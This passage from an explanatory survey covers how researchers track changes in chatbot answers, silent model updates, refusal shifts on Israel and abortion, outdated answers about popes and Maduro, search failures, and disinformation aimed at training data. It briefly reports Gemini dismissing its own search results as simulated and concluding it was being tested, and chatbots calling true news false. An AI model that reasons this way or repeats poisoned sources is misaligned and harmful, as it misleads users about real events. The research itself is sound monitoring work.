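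Repeated questioning can show that a chatbot's answers changed, when they changed and by how much, provided the change is larger than the ordinary variation between replies. Chen and colleagues measured this variation by asking the same version again, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives their two rates of disagreement as 2.8 and 7.0 percent. The method cannot show why answers changed, because outsiders see only the replies. It also cannot show which answer was right. GPT-4's answers about prime numbers clearly got worse, but we know this only because mathematics settles which numbers are prime. GPT-4 also became more reluctant to answer opinion surveys, which may have been an improvement.

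### Daily questions during the 2024 US election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 models from 23 July 2024 until a week after the presidential election. The researchers wrote 22 versions of each of 573 questions, for example by adding "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They gave the models most of these prompts almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

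The researchers separated questions whose answers should not depend on the campaign, which they called endogenous, from 415 exogenous questions, whose answers might. One endogenous question was about the debate over healthcare in the US before 2024, and one exogenous question was about which candidate voters trusted most on the economy. If answers to endogenous questions change, the system has probably changed, but answers to exogenous questions may also change because of the news. Eight of the models had no web access and served as a second control, because the news could not reach them unless the developer changed something.

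The answers were free text, so the researchers needed a way to measure how much two of them differed. They used a small language model that converts a text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two embeddings **u** and **v** is

1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their vector lengths. Identical embeddings have a distance of 0, and embeddings at right angles have a distance of 1. For example, the distance between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2.

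For each question, Cen and colleagues measured how far each day's answer was from the average embedding for the whole period. A lasting change usually appears as a jump in this distance. But if a model gave one answer for the first half of the study and another for the second half, both would be about equally far from the average, and the graph would show almost no jump. A change in mid-September, halfway through the study, would therefore have been hard to see. The distance also doesn't show whether a model changed its claim or only its wording.

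The clearest jump came on 2 October and appeared only in GPT-4o's answers. Around that date, OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from the version released in May to the one released in August, so the jump shows that the method can detect a real update.

Another jump, on 3 September, has no known cause. It affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it was prominent in predictions and exit-poll questions but not in questions about how elections work. The changes in wording were small. When asked how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give percentages both before and after that date, but afterwards it typically began with an apology and added that Harris and Trump were not confirmed as the nominees. That addition was out of date, because Harris had been the Democratic nominee for a month.

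A change in Cen and colleagues' own software could explain a shared jump more easily than changes to the models could. Rival companies seldom change several models on the same day, and the researchers had requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a dated version name, which is supposed to keep referring to the same model. They did switch to a different Perplexity model on 3 September, but they report no change in how they questioned the others. Gemini's answers also stayed steady, which is some evidence against a software change.

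Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted again around 24 September, also for no known reason. One day it predicted that exit polls would show "a net unfavorable rating" for Harris, and the next day it referred instead to "the challenges she faces in public perception". A fourth jump, in mid-October, affected a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had connected to Google Search. The researchers had cut off every reply at 128 tokens (pieces of text, each about a word or less) to save money, and unfinished answers became more common around the time of the jump, which may explain it.

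The models' answers also varied from day to day. Cen and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero for the models without web access. At zero, a model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so an unchanged model should give the same answer to the same question. Yet when the researchers asked for recent stories about Joe Biden, Gemini 1.0 Pro sometimes described the investigation into his son and sometimes the classified documents found at his home.

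They could not identify the source of this variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe two likely sources in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A company's computers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also go to different chips. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. Two different answers are therefore weak evidence of an update, even at temperature zero.

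All these results came through APIs. Cen and colleagues left out the chat apps that most people use, because the apps limited the number of questions and would have kept earlier ones in memory.

### Political answers over months and across versions

For *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 topics and came from real changes in regulation. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right, by an amount that varied with the topic and model. The shifts often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

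The link with releases suggests that much of the movement came from the companies' changes rather than the week's news. But a release usually brings newer training text as well as new post-training, so some of the movement could still be justified updating. This is especially plausible for questions about regulation, since a government may carry out or drop a rule within 36 weeks. More hedging is welcome if a model had been too sure about the effects of a tariff, but not if it starts to hedge on settled facts. A trend that continued predictably from release to release would also be a sign of error.

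*Turning Right* (2025), an earlier study from Peking University, used the Political Compass Test, a website that places people on a political map by their answers to 62 questions. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that the researchers repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each of several ChatGPT models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time but stayed in the "libertarian left" part of the map.

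The Peking researchers suggested three causes: different training data, updates to the chatbot, and the number of interactions with users. They wrote that models like ChatGPT continually learn from user feedback. But a deployed model learns from conversations only if its developer collects the feedback and retrains it, or stores facts about a user in the chatbot's memory. If users did push ChatGPT to the right, they probably did so through OpenAI's training decisions.

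Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used dated version names so that others could test the same models again. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning, although they still produced progressive personality profiles. Such a comparison shows how models differ, but it cannot show the day an app's users began to get different answers or detect a change to the system prompt of an already released version.

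The three studies used different questions but all found a shift to the right, so the shift is probably real, at least for OpenAI's models. The studies do not show that the newer answers are fairer. In the two ChatGPT studies, the models started on the left of the tests and moved towards the middle, but the middle of a questionnaire is not necessarily neutral, and political questionnaires have other weaknesses.

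### Thirty days with consumer chat apps

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested the apps that ordinary people use. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev questioned five configurations twice a day: Mistral's chatbot in its Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each run used a new temporary chat, so earlier conversations could not influence it.

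The chatbots scored 40 actions of the last four US administrations, such as the Affordable Care Act and the 2025 tariffs, from −5 to +5 for their effect on Americans' flourishing over 50 years. They also rated 15 hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college, from 1 to 5. They gave a confidence rating and a short comment with every score. The experiment produced 16,500 judgments, 12,000 of them about the presidential actions.

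Let *v*(*t*, *i*) be a chatbot's score for one item on day *t*, in the first or second run of that day (*i* = 1 or 2). Vasilyev defined the drift over *d* days as

drift(*d*) = 1 / (4 |*T*<sub>*d*</sub>|) × Σ |*v*(*t* + *d*, *i*) − *v*(*t*, *j*)|

Here |*T*<sub>*d*</sub>| = 30 − *d* is the number of pairs of days *d* days apart. The sum covers all these pairs and the four ways of matching a run from the later day with a run from the earlier one. The result is the average gap between two scores given *d* days apart. Suppose a chatbot scores a law +2 and +3 on Monday, and +3 both times on Friday. The four gaps are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the drift for that pair of days is 0.5.

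Random variation also produces gaps, so the drift has to be compared with the gap between two runs on the same day. Averaged over the 40 actions, the gaps were:

| Scores compared | Average gap | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 points | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same configuration, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 points | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different configurations, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 points | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

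For most users, then, waiting almost a month changed a judgment less than switching to another company's chatbot.

Part of the increase between the first two rows is probably not drift. Vasilyev shuffled the list of items every day but used the same order for both runs on a given day, so only same-day runs received identical prompts. The average gap was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger between runs a day apart than between runs on the same day, although one day of news could hardly change the verdict on a law passed in 2010. Vasilyev attributes most of this difference to the new order, but the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the order from the effect of a day passing. Shuffling the list separately for each run would have separated them.

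The growth in the gap after the first day is a better measure of drift, because every comparison between days involves two different orders. As the time between answers increased from one day to 25, the gap for the actions grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. For the reforms, it grew less or not at all.

Chatbots also seldom disagreed about whether an action had been good or bad. When two configurations judged the same action on the same day, they gave scores with opposite signs in 4.3 percent of cases and scores more than one point apart in 12 percent. Two runs of the same configuration gave scores with opposite signs in under 1 percent of cases for the Claude models, 2.3 percent for Mistral and almost 4 percent for Gemini. Chatbots disagreed much more about a few actions. For example, the expanded admission of migrants under Biden got a positive score in 54 percent of responses,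 a negative one in 29 percent and zero in 17 percent.

All five configurations gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones, but this agreement does not show that the judgments were right. As Vasilyev points out, models trained on similar text may share errors. Weighing a president's actions also involves values on which informed people differ. Opus 5 helped select the actions it later judged. The study used one prompt, in English, for each set of items, and three of the five configurations came from Anthropic.

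### Three changes that users could hardly see

The averages hide three episodes in which the services themselves appear to have changed:

| Chatbot | Dates in 2026 | Change in its judgments | What a user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, both settings | Five days between 15 and 21 September | Many more zero scores, more hedging, lower confidence | Nothing outside the judgments |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21 and 23–24 September | Longer comments, reforms rated less beneficial and less contested | A different knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it |
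| Mistral | From 27 September | Much longer comments, milder scores, lower confidence | A renamed private mode, then a missing menu option |

Vasilyev noticed the Sonnet episode by asking the model for its knowledge cutoff every day. It usually gave January 2026, but on six days it gave the end of August. On those days its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71, and it gave presidential actions a score of zero about twice as often. On 22 September, in the middle of the episode, it gave January again and its comments returned to their usual length.

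To check whether chance could explain the difference, Vasilyev tested all 475,020 ways of choosing six days from the 29 on which the model had given a single cutoff. Fewer than one in 10,000 produced a difference in comment length as large as the real one. A model's statement about its own cutoff is unreliable, but here the stated cutoff changed together with the answers, which suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same name.

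Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The company had announced the move in its release notes but does not say which model the new version uses. After the move, average confidence in the presidential judgments fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the average size of the scores, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The new system was also more consistent between runs and closer to the other chatbots. It is unclear from these changes whether its judgments improved.

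Mistral's case also shows how the drift formula can make a sudden change look gradual. Only one of the 29 pairs of days that are one day apart spans the switch, compared with ten of the 20 pairs that are ten days apart and all five pairs that are 25 days apart. The measured drift therefore rises steadily with the gap between days, although the system changed mostly in one step. An evaluator also needs to plot the daily averages to see that step.

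The change in Opus 5 was the hardest to notice. The model's stated knowledge cutoff and the length of its comments were the same as usual, but the share of zero scores, normally between 0.2 and 2.5 percent, rose to 8 percent at one effort setting and 14 percent at the other. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev was still using Opus 5. Anthropic published no new system prompt for Opus 5 during the experiment, so the cause is unknown.

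Vasilyev picked the five odd days after looking at the data, which makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern. As a stricter test, Vasilyev compared all days before 22 September with all days from that date on. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed significantly, even though the earlier period included four normal days.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the company does not disclose. Such changes include those to the system prompt, filters or search tool as well as to the model itself. The paper examines nine companies that sell access to their models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine offer dated or numbered version names, but only two publish a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify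 that the current system is the one the company described in its safety tests.

A chatbot can change a lot while keeping the same general API name. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

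### Refusals about Israel and abortion

A chatbot can also stop answering a question it used to answer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia articles and records when they refuse. It uses 3,121 articles on 421 topics, such as gun policy and religion. The researchers kept each article's text fixed so that edits to Wikipedia could not affect the results. In 2025 they tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek about every two weeks.

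Refusals were rare overall, at 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 percent for GPT-5. The drop is consistent with OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. Refusal rates on some topics also changed without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's image in the world rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. The war in Gaza and ceasefire talks were in the news at the time. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0 to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon afterwards. The Texas legislature was then debating a bill to let people sue distributors of abortion pills, and passed it on 3 September. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate was back to normal a week later.

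These percentages come from the ten or fewer articles the researchers kept for each topic, so the increase for Israel amounts to at most four articles. GPT-5's increase for abortion came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The researchers also tried each article only once in the regular rounds, so chance could have produced part of either increase.

Dai and colleagues therefore ran some of the abortion articles through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time. It refused "Abortion" outright 88 times and avoided repeating the article the other 12 times. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular rounds. A single attempt at an article like that has a one-in-four chance of missing the refusals. The model never refused the control article, "Skilled worker".

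The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably did increase. The 100 repeats from September show convincingly that GPT-4.1 was refusing these articles then, but the researchers had no comparable set from August.

Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about why the refusals rose. OpenAI had announced no change of policy on either subject. The patterns could reflect pressure on the company, an unrelated update or chance. With 52 categories of articles to watch and political news every week, some increases will coincide with a related event by accident. Identifying the cause may take OpenAI's internal records, because more questioning of the chatbot could not establish it.

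The reasons that models give for refusing do little to explain why they refuse. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70 percent of its refusals. It declined to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing in part its "extraordinary length", yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

A count of refusals can also miss a change for the worse. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat an article about Taiwan in English. By April, it was producing a different text instead, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman's refusal rate includes only explicit refusals, so a change like this would lower the rate even though users would be less likely to realise that anything was missing.

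### The case for permanent monitoring

Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, and Engler argue that occasional audits are not enough. They want permanent systems that put the same questions to chatbots every day or week and keep the replies, mainly because nobody can collect past answers later. If historians want to know what chatbots told voters about a candidate in October 2026, they will have only the answers that somebody saved at the time. Metaxa and Engler compare these systems to the surveys that follow families and workers for decades, which governments support because one-off studies can't replace them.

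They add that chatbots change often, work inside larger products with their own filters, and adapt to each user. This adaptation also limits what monitoring can achieve. AI Watchman uses APIs and Vasilyev used temporary chats, so neither recorded what a person with two years of stored memories would have seen. A monitor could create artificial users with different histories, but would have to repeat every question for each of them.

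Cost is the most immediate obstacle. The election study by Cen and colleagues cost about $33,500 over less than four months, not counting free credits from OpenAI and Google. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 if it tried each article once. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times, and 25 repeats would raise the yearly cost to about $280,000 to $360,000.

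Asking a chatbot the same question dozens of times detects only large changes in its replies. If a model refuses a request half the time, 20 attempts measure its refusal rate to within about 22 percentage points, and 100 attempts to within about 10. Averaging over many related questions gives a more precise result, but may hide a change that affects only one of them.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a far cheaper way to detect changes in a model. Some APIs return each token, or piece of text, with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates. The researchers send the prompt "x", request a one-token reply, and repeat this several times to average out fluctuations. They then compare the average log probabilities with earlier ones. In tests on small open models, the method detected changes as slight as a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's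 prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

They used it to watch 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes. The method works only where the provider reveals these probabilities, as providers did for 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many companies' models. It also reacts to new chips or software as readily as to retraining, and it does not show whether any answer about vaccines or elections has changed. A monitor could use it to decide when to pay for the full set of questions.

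Companies can also obstruct this work. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they examined have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in a way that may discourage outside tests. Metaxa and Engler expect some companies to take researchers to court, as social media companies have done, and want laws that protect auditing and monitoring. They also ask companies to make research access cheaper, but warn researchers not to depend on it, because social media platforms have repeatedly changed or restricted the data they offer.

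## Experiments and cases in which the facts had changed

If a monitor records the same answer from a chatbot every week, that answer may be out of date. Chatbots often miss changes in the facts, even when they can search the web. They also report changes that never happened.

### Why a model gives a stale answer

One cause is that training text can contain more about the old fact than the new one. Training text that ended in June 2025 would include twelve years of articles about Pope Francis but only a few weeks of articles about Pope Leo XIV. If a user asks who the pope is without giving a date, a model trained on this text may still be most likely to answer "Francis", even though the text covered his death.

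New collections of web pages also contain a lot of old text. *Dated Data* (2024) tested how well models predicted successive versions of the same documents, such as Wikipedia articles, and treated the date of the version a model predicted best as the model's effective cutoff for that source. Effective cutoffs often differed drastically from the published ones and varied between sources. The paper traced this partly to older pages in recent web crawls and partly to incomplete removal of duplicates, which can leave many near-copies of an old page in the training text. A model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 could therefore answer a tax question with the rules of 2022.

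Asking the model for its cutoff may not help. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared three dates for OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI gave the cutoff as July 2024, the model's reliable knowledge ended in September 2023, and the model's own answer was September 2021. The model still tried to answer questions about later events.

A model also can't tell the date by itself. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that after post-training, models behave as if the current year were within one year of their training cutoff, although people may go on using them for much longer. Developers can supply the date, as Anthropic does in Claude's system prompt, but this may not be enough. The paper found that existing methods that updated the year a model states had little effect on the year it associates with the present in ordinary text. A model might therefore give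 today's date correctly and then describe last year's election as still to come.

A chatbot with a search tool can avoid these problems, but only if it searches. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training text ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 percent of the news questions and only 1 percent of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly.

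Wording affected whether the models searched. About 58 percent of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent", which a question like "Who is the pope?" lacks. Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by taking the share of questions on which it searched and answered correctly, then subtracting the share on which it failed to act on its lack of knowledge, usually by not searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without.

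A model may reject new information, even after a search. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Gemini 3 without internet access. When he told it the year, it accused him of trickery, and it accepted the year only once it could reach the web. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes Gemini's reasoning about a real news event, in which it called its own search results "almost certainly simulated" and concluded that someone was testing it.

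### Three chatbots that still named Francis as pope

Leo XIV had been pope for about three weeks when journalists in the EBU's audit asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot who the pope was. All three products could search the web, which was one reason the EBU had chosen them. The journalists also asked each chatbot to use reporting from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible.

| Chatbot and date | What it wrote | Source it cited | Likely failure |
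|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in Swedish, 28 May 2025 | Francis is the current leader of the Church | Wikipedia's page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle | The search found nothing useful, and the model fell back on memory |
| Gemini, in Dutch, 29 May 2025 | Francis is pope | None | It probably did not search |
| Copilot, in Dutch, 30 May 2025 | Francis is pope, and he died on 21 April 2025 | Dutch Wikipedia's page about Francis | It had the new fact but did not apply it |

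ChatGPT's odd citation may have resulted from the request to use Yle's reporting. Copilot's answer is the most revealing because better search would not have prevented it. Anyone who knows that a pope has died can work out that he is no longer pope, even without knowing his successor.

These are three examples from about 90 answers to the question, so they show how the error arises but not how common it is. EBU found the same pattern elsewhere. When asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006, so in this case the outdated information came from the web. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) also reports that a chatbot named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

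### Chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about the capture. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT replied, "That didn’t happen". Perplexity answered that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025" and suggested that the user had seen misinformation.

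Wired called this expected behaviour, since the training text of the ChatGPT version it used ended in September 2024. CJR disagrees. Its researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the age of its training text cannot fully explain the first answer. CJR concludes that ChatGPT had skipped the search the first time. Searching costs money and takes time, so chatbots follow automatic rules about when to search, which companies do not publish. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

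The retest leaves some doubt, because two more days of coverage had also made the news easier to find. But only some of the chatbots in Wired's test got it wrong, which suggests that chatbots could already find the first reports. CJR is right to call the failure a product defect, because companies advertise live search as the remedy for old training text and users cannot see whether a search ran.

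*How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published by the Indian news site Republic World on 5 January, reports a test with a different result. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed Maduro's capture. ChatGPT collected news reports about it but treated them as speculation, later called the event fictitious, and wrote that Donald Trump was not the sitting president. The article identifies the model as GPT-5.2, with training data up to 31 August 2025. By then Trump had been in office for seven months, so the cutoff cannot explain that mistake. One reporter's test proves little about how often this happens, but it shows that a model can find the news and still answer wrongly because it treats the news as implausible.

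Denying an event is worse than failing to report it, because a user who is told that a true story is false may stop believing accurate news. In EBU's audit, two broadcasters asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini replied that none had been, that the story "likely" came from misinformation, and that the user might be thinking of a film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

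### Benchmarks of changing facts

In 2023, Vu and colleagues introduced FreshQA, the best-known early test of such questions. It has 600 questions, some of them built on false premises, and its maintainers update the answers every week, according to *OKBench* (2025). The questions stay the same, and newer models can answer many of them from memory. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without search, scored 74.3 percent on FreshQA but only 20.5 percent on the paper's own questions about recent news. A high FreshQA score today is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot searches well.

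*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts, selected from FreshQA and two harder benchmarks. The hardest, SealQA, consists of questions that experts rewrote until leading models consistently failed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

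| Model | All questions, from memory | All questions, with search | FreshQA part, with search | SealQA part, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 | 85.7 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 | 75.5 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 79.6 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 | 17.4 | 34.7 | 10.9 |

Search helped every model, though it barely helped Gemma. The scores are low partly because of how the experts wrote the questions, so they do not measure how often users get wrong answers. Companies have also released newer models since.

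Benchmarks also become outdated. Hu and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found cases in which the reference answer was wrong. In 76 percent of these, the correct answer had changed since the reference answer was written. An evaluator who uses an old answer key will mark a chatbot wrong for giving the current answer.

The researchers then looked for the cause of each genuine failure. Their program checked whether the search had returned the necessary pages, then gave the model only those pages. If the model answered correctly but failed again when the program put the other pages back, the researchers counted the failure as distraction. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main problem was mistakes after retrieval, most of which came from distraction by conflicting pages.

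This seems to contradict Suzgun and colleagues, who traced most errors on same-day news to retrieval. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the chatbot found no sufficiently relevant page in 38.8 percent of the errors, and answered from a related page with different facts in 32.7 percent. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors, which the BBC's Hindi service had put at 7 percent. The chatbot found a figure of 10 to 12 percent on an English trade site and answered 10.

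The studies probably differ because of the questions they asked. Suzgun and colleagues asked for details from one article published that day, so the chatbot mainly had to find the article. Hu and colleagues asked about facts that had changed over time, for which a search returns several versions. A chatbot asked about this morning's peace talks mostly needs to find the right page, but one asked who holds a sporting record has to choose between pages that give different answers.

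### Old pages, forged pages and the model's own memory

In two earlier benchmarks, picking the newest page was enough to get most answers right, because nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct one. Hu and colleagues show why this rule fails more generally. Suppose the question is who has won the most Album of the Year awards. A page from before February 2024 lists two sound engineers tied at four wins each. A page from 2026 says Taylor Swift has the most, but it counts only performing artists, so a model that picks the newer page gets the wrong answer.

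To measure this, they gave smaller models fixed sets of documents and switched off web search. Some sets included forgeries, either old pages with new dates or copies of correct pages with the names changed.

| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini, % correct | Qwen3.8-27B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ones only | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
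| With forgeries as well, web addresses visible | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same documents, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

The sets were similar in length, so the kind of document mattered more than the amount of text. The models also relied heavily on labels. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web addresses of correct and forged pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Relying on addresses is reasonable when they are genuine, but anyone can put a new date on an old page.

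Retrieved pages can also conflict with what a model remembers from training, and these experiments provide less evidence about which it follows. Copilot named Francis as pope while giving the date of his death. In another of EBU's examples, Gemini cited a White House page but still described Trump's return to office as only a possibility. Both seem to have relied on memory over the retrieved pages. This may also explain some of the 30 percent of questions that GPT-5.4-mini got wrong when given only correct documents, but misread tables and faulty reasoning could also explain them. When the chatbots tested by Suzgun and colleagues found the right article, they nearly always used it correctly, but those questions concerned details so new that the models had no old answer to override. A more direct test would start with answers a model reliably gives from memory, then supply one document that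 contradicts each of them.

### Sources that disagree for different reasons

Search results can conflict because some are old, some are false, or informed people disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that each case calls for a different kind of reply. They collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each. Two trained annotators sorted every question by the kind of conflict in its results and settled their differences, then a third reviewed the labels.

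| Relation between the sources | Questions | Example | Reply it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer without added doubt |
| Different answers that can all be true | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | A combined answer, not a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the disagreement |
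| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | The latest figure, perhaps with a note about older ones |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The correct answer, ignoring the false source |

The categories are close to settled, contested and changing questions, except that a chatbot must recognise them from a handful of web pages. For the number of countries where same-sex marriage is legal, the sources gave 35, 37 and 38. The number had risen over time, so a chatbot would be wrong to report that experts disagreed. The reverse mistake is to treat the newest page as an update when it is wrong, as the revised CDC page on vaccines and autism was.

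Cattan and colleagues gave each model the question and the search results. Where a question had one correct answer, the models included it 87 to 92 percent of the time. But only 59 to 68 percent of all replies took the right form. This rose to 88 to 91 percent when the researchers told the models which kind of conflict they faced. The models could evidently write the right kind of reply, but often failed to recognise which kind was needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best at naming the kind of conflict, was right 65 percent of the time.

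Questions on which opinions really differed were the hardest. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode answered in the right form on 36 percent of them, compared with 74 percent where sources were outdated or false and 78 percent where sources agreed. It typically gave one view or strongly favoured one. When it erred on questions with a single answer, it tended to hedge or list several possibilities.

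Asking the model to identify the conflict before replying raised its score on differences of opinion from 36 to 73 percent. Its score where the sources agreed fell from 78 to 75 percent, perhaps because the extra step sometimes led the model to report disagreement where there was none. Developers who add such a step should check that it does not produce false balance on settled questions.

The models in this study are now old. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies, including its own, though its judgments matched human ones in 89 percent of a sample. The study also has only five cases of misinformation, so it shows little about how models handle false sources. Cattan and colleagues found so few because Google usually keeps misinformation out of its top ten results.

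### Updating too readily

False pages do reach chatbots when little else exists on a subject, as in the first hours of a news story. Researchers call this lack of reliable coverage a data void. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often where there were many doubtful sources and few reliable ones.

Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video made to look like the work of the French magazine Le Point. It claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. In NPR's own test, Meta AI presented the claim as the magazine's reporting and did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

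Some publishers may create such material for machines to read. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites based in Moscow, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites recycle content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network's main purpose was probably to influence language models instead of human readers, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". The tactic could work if the articles enter the training text of future models or if a chatbot finds them when it searches.

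Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) recounts a March 2025 NewsGuard report that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers acted on this concern by removing the network's sites, along with others under EU sanctions, from their training data.

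*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, disputes NewsGuard's finding. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 prompts about the network's claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 replies, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used the site to support a falsehood.

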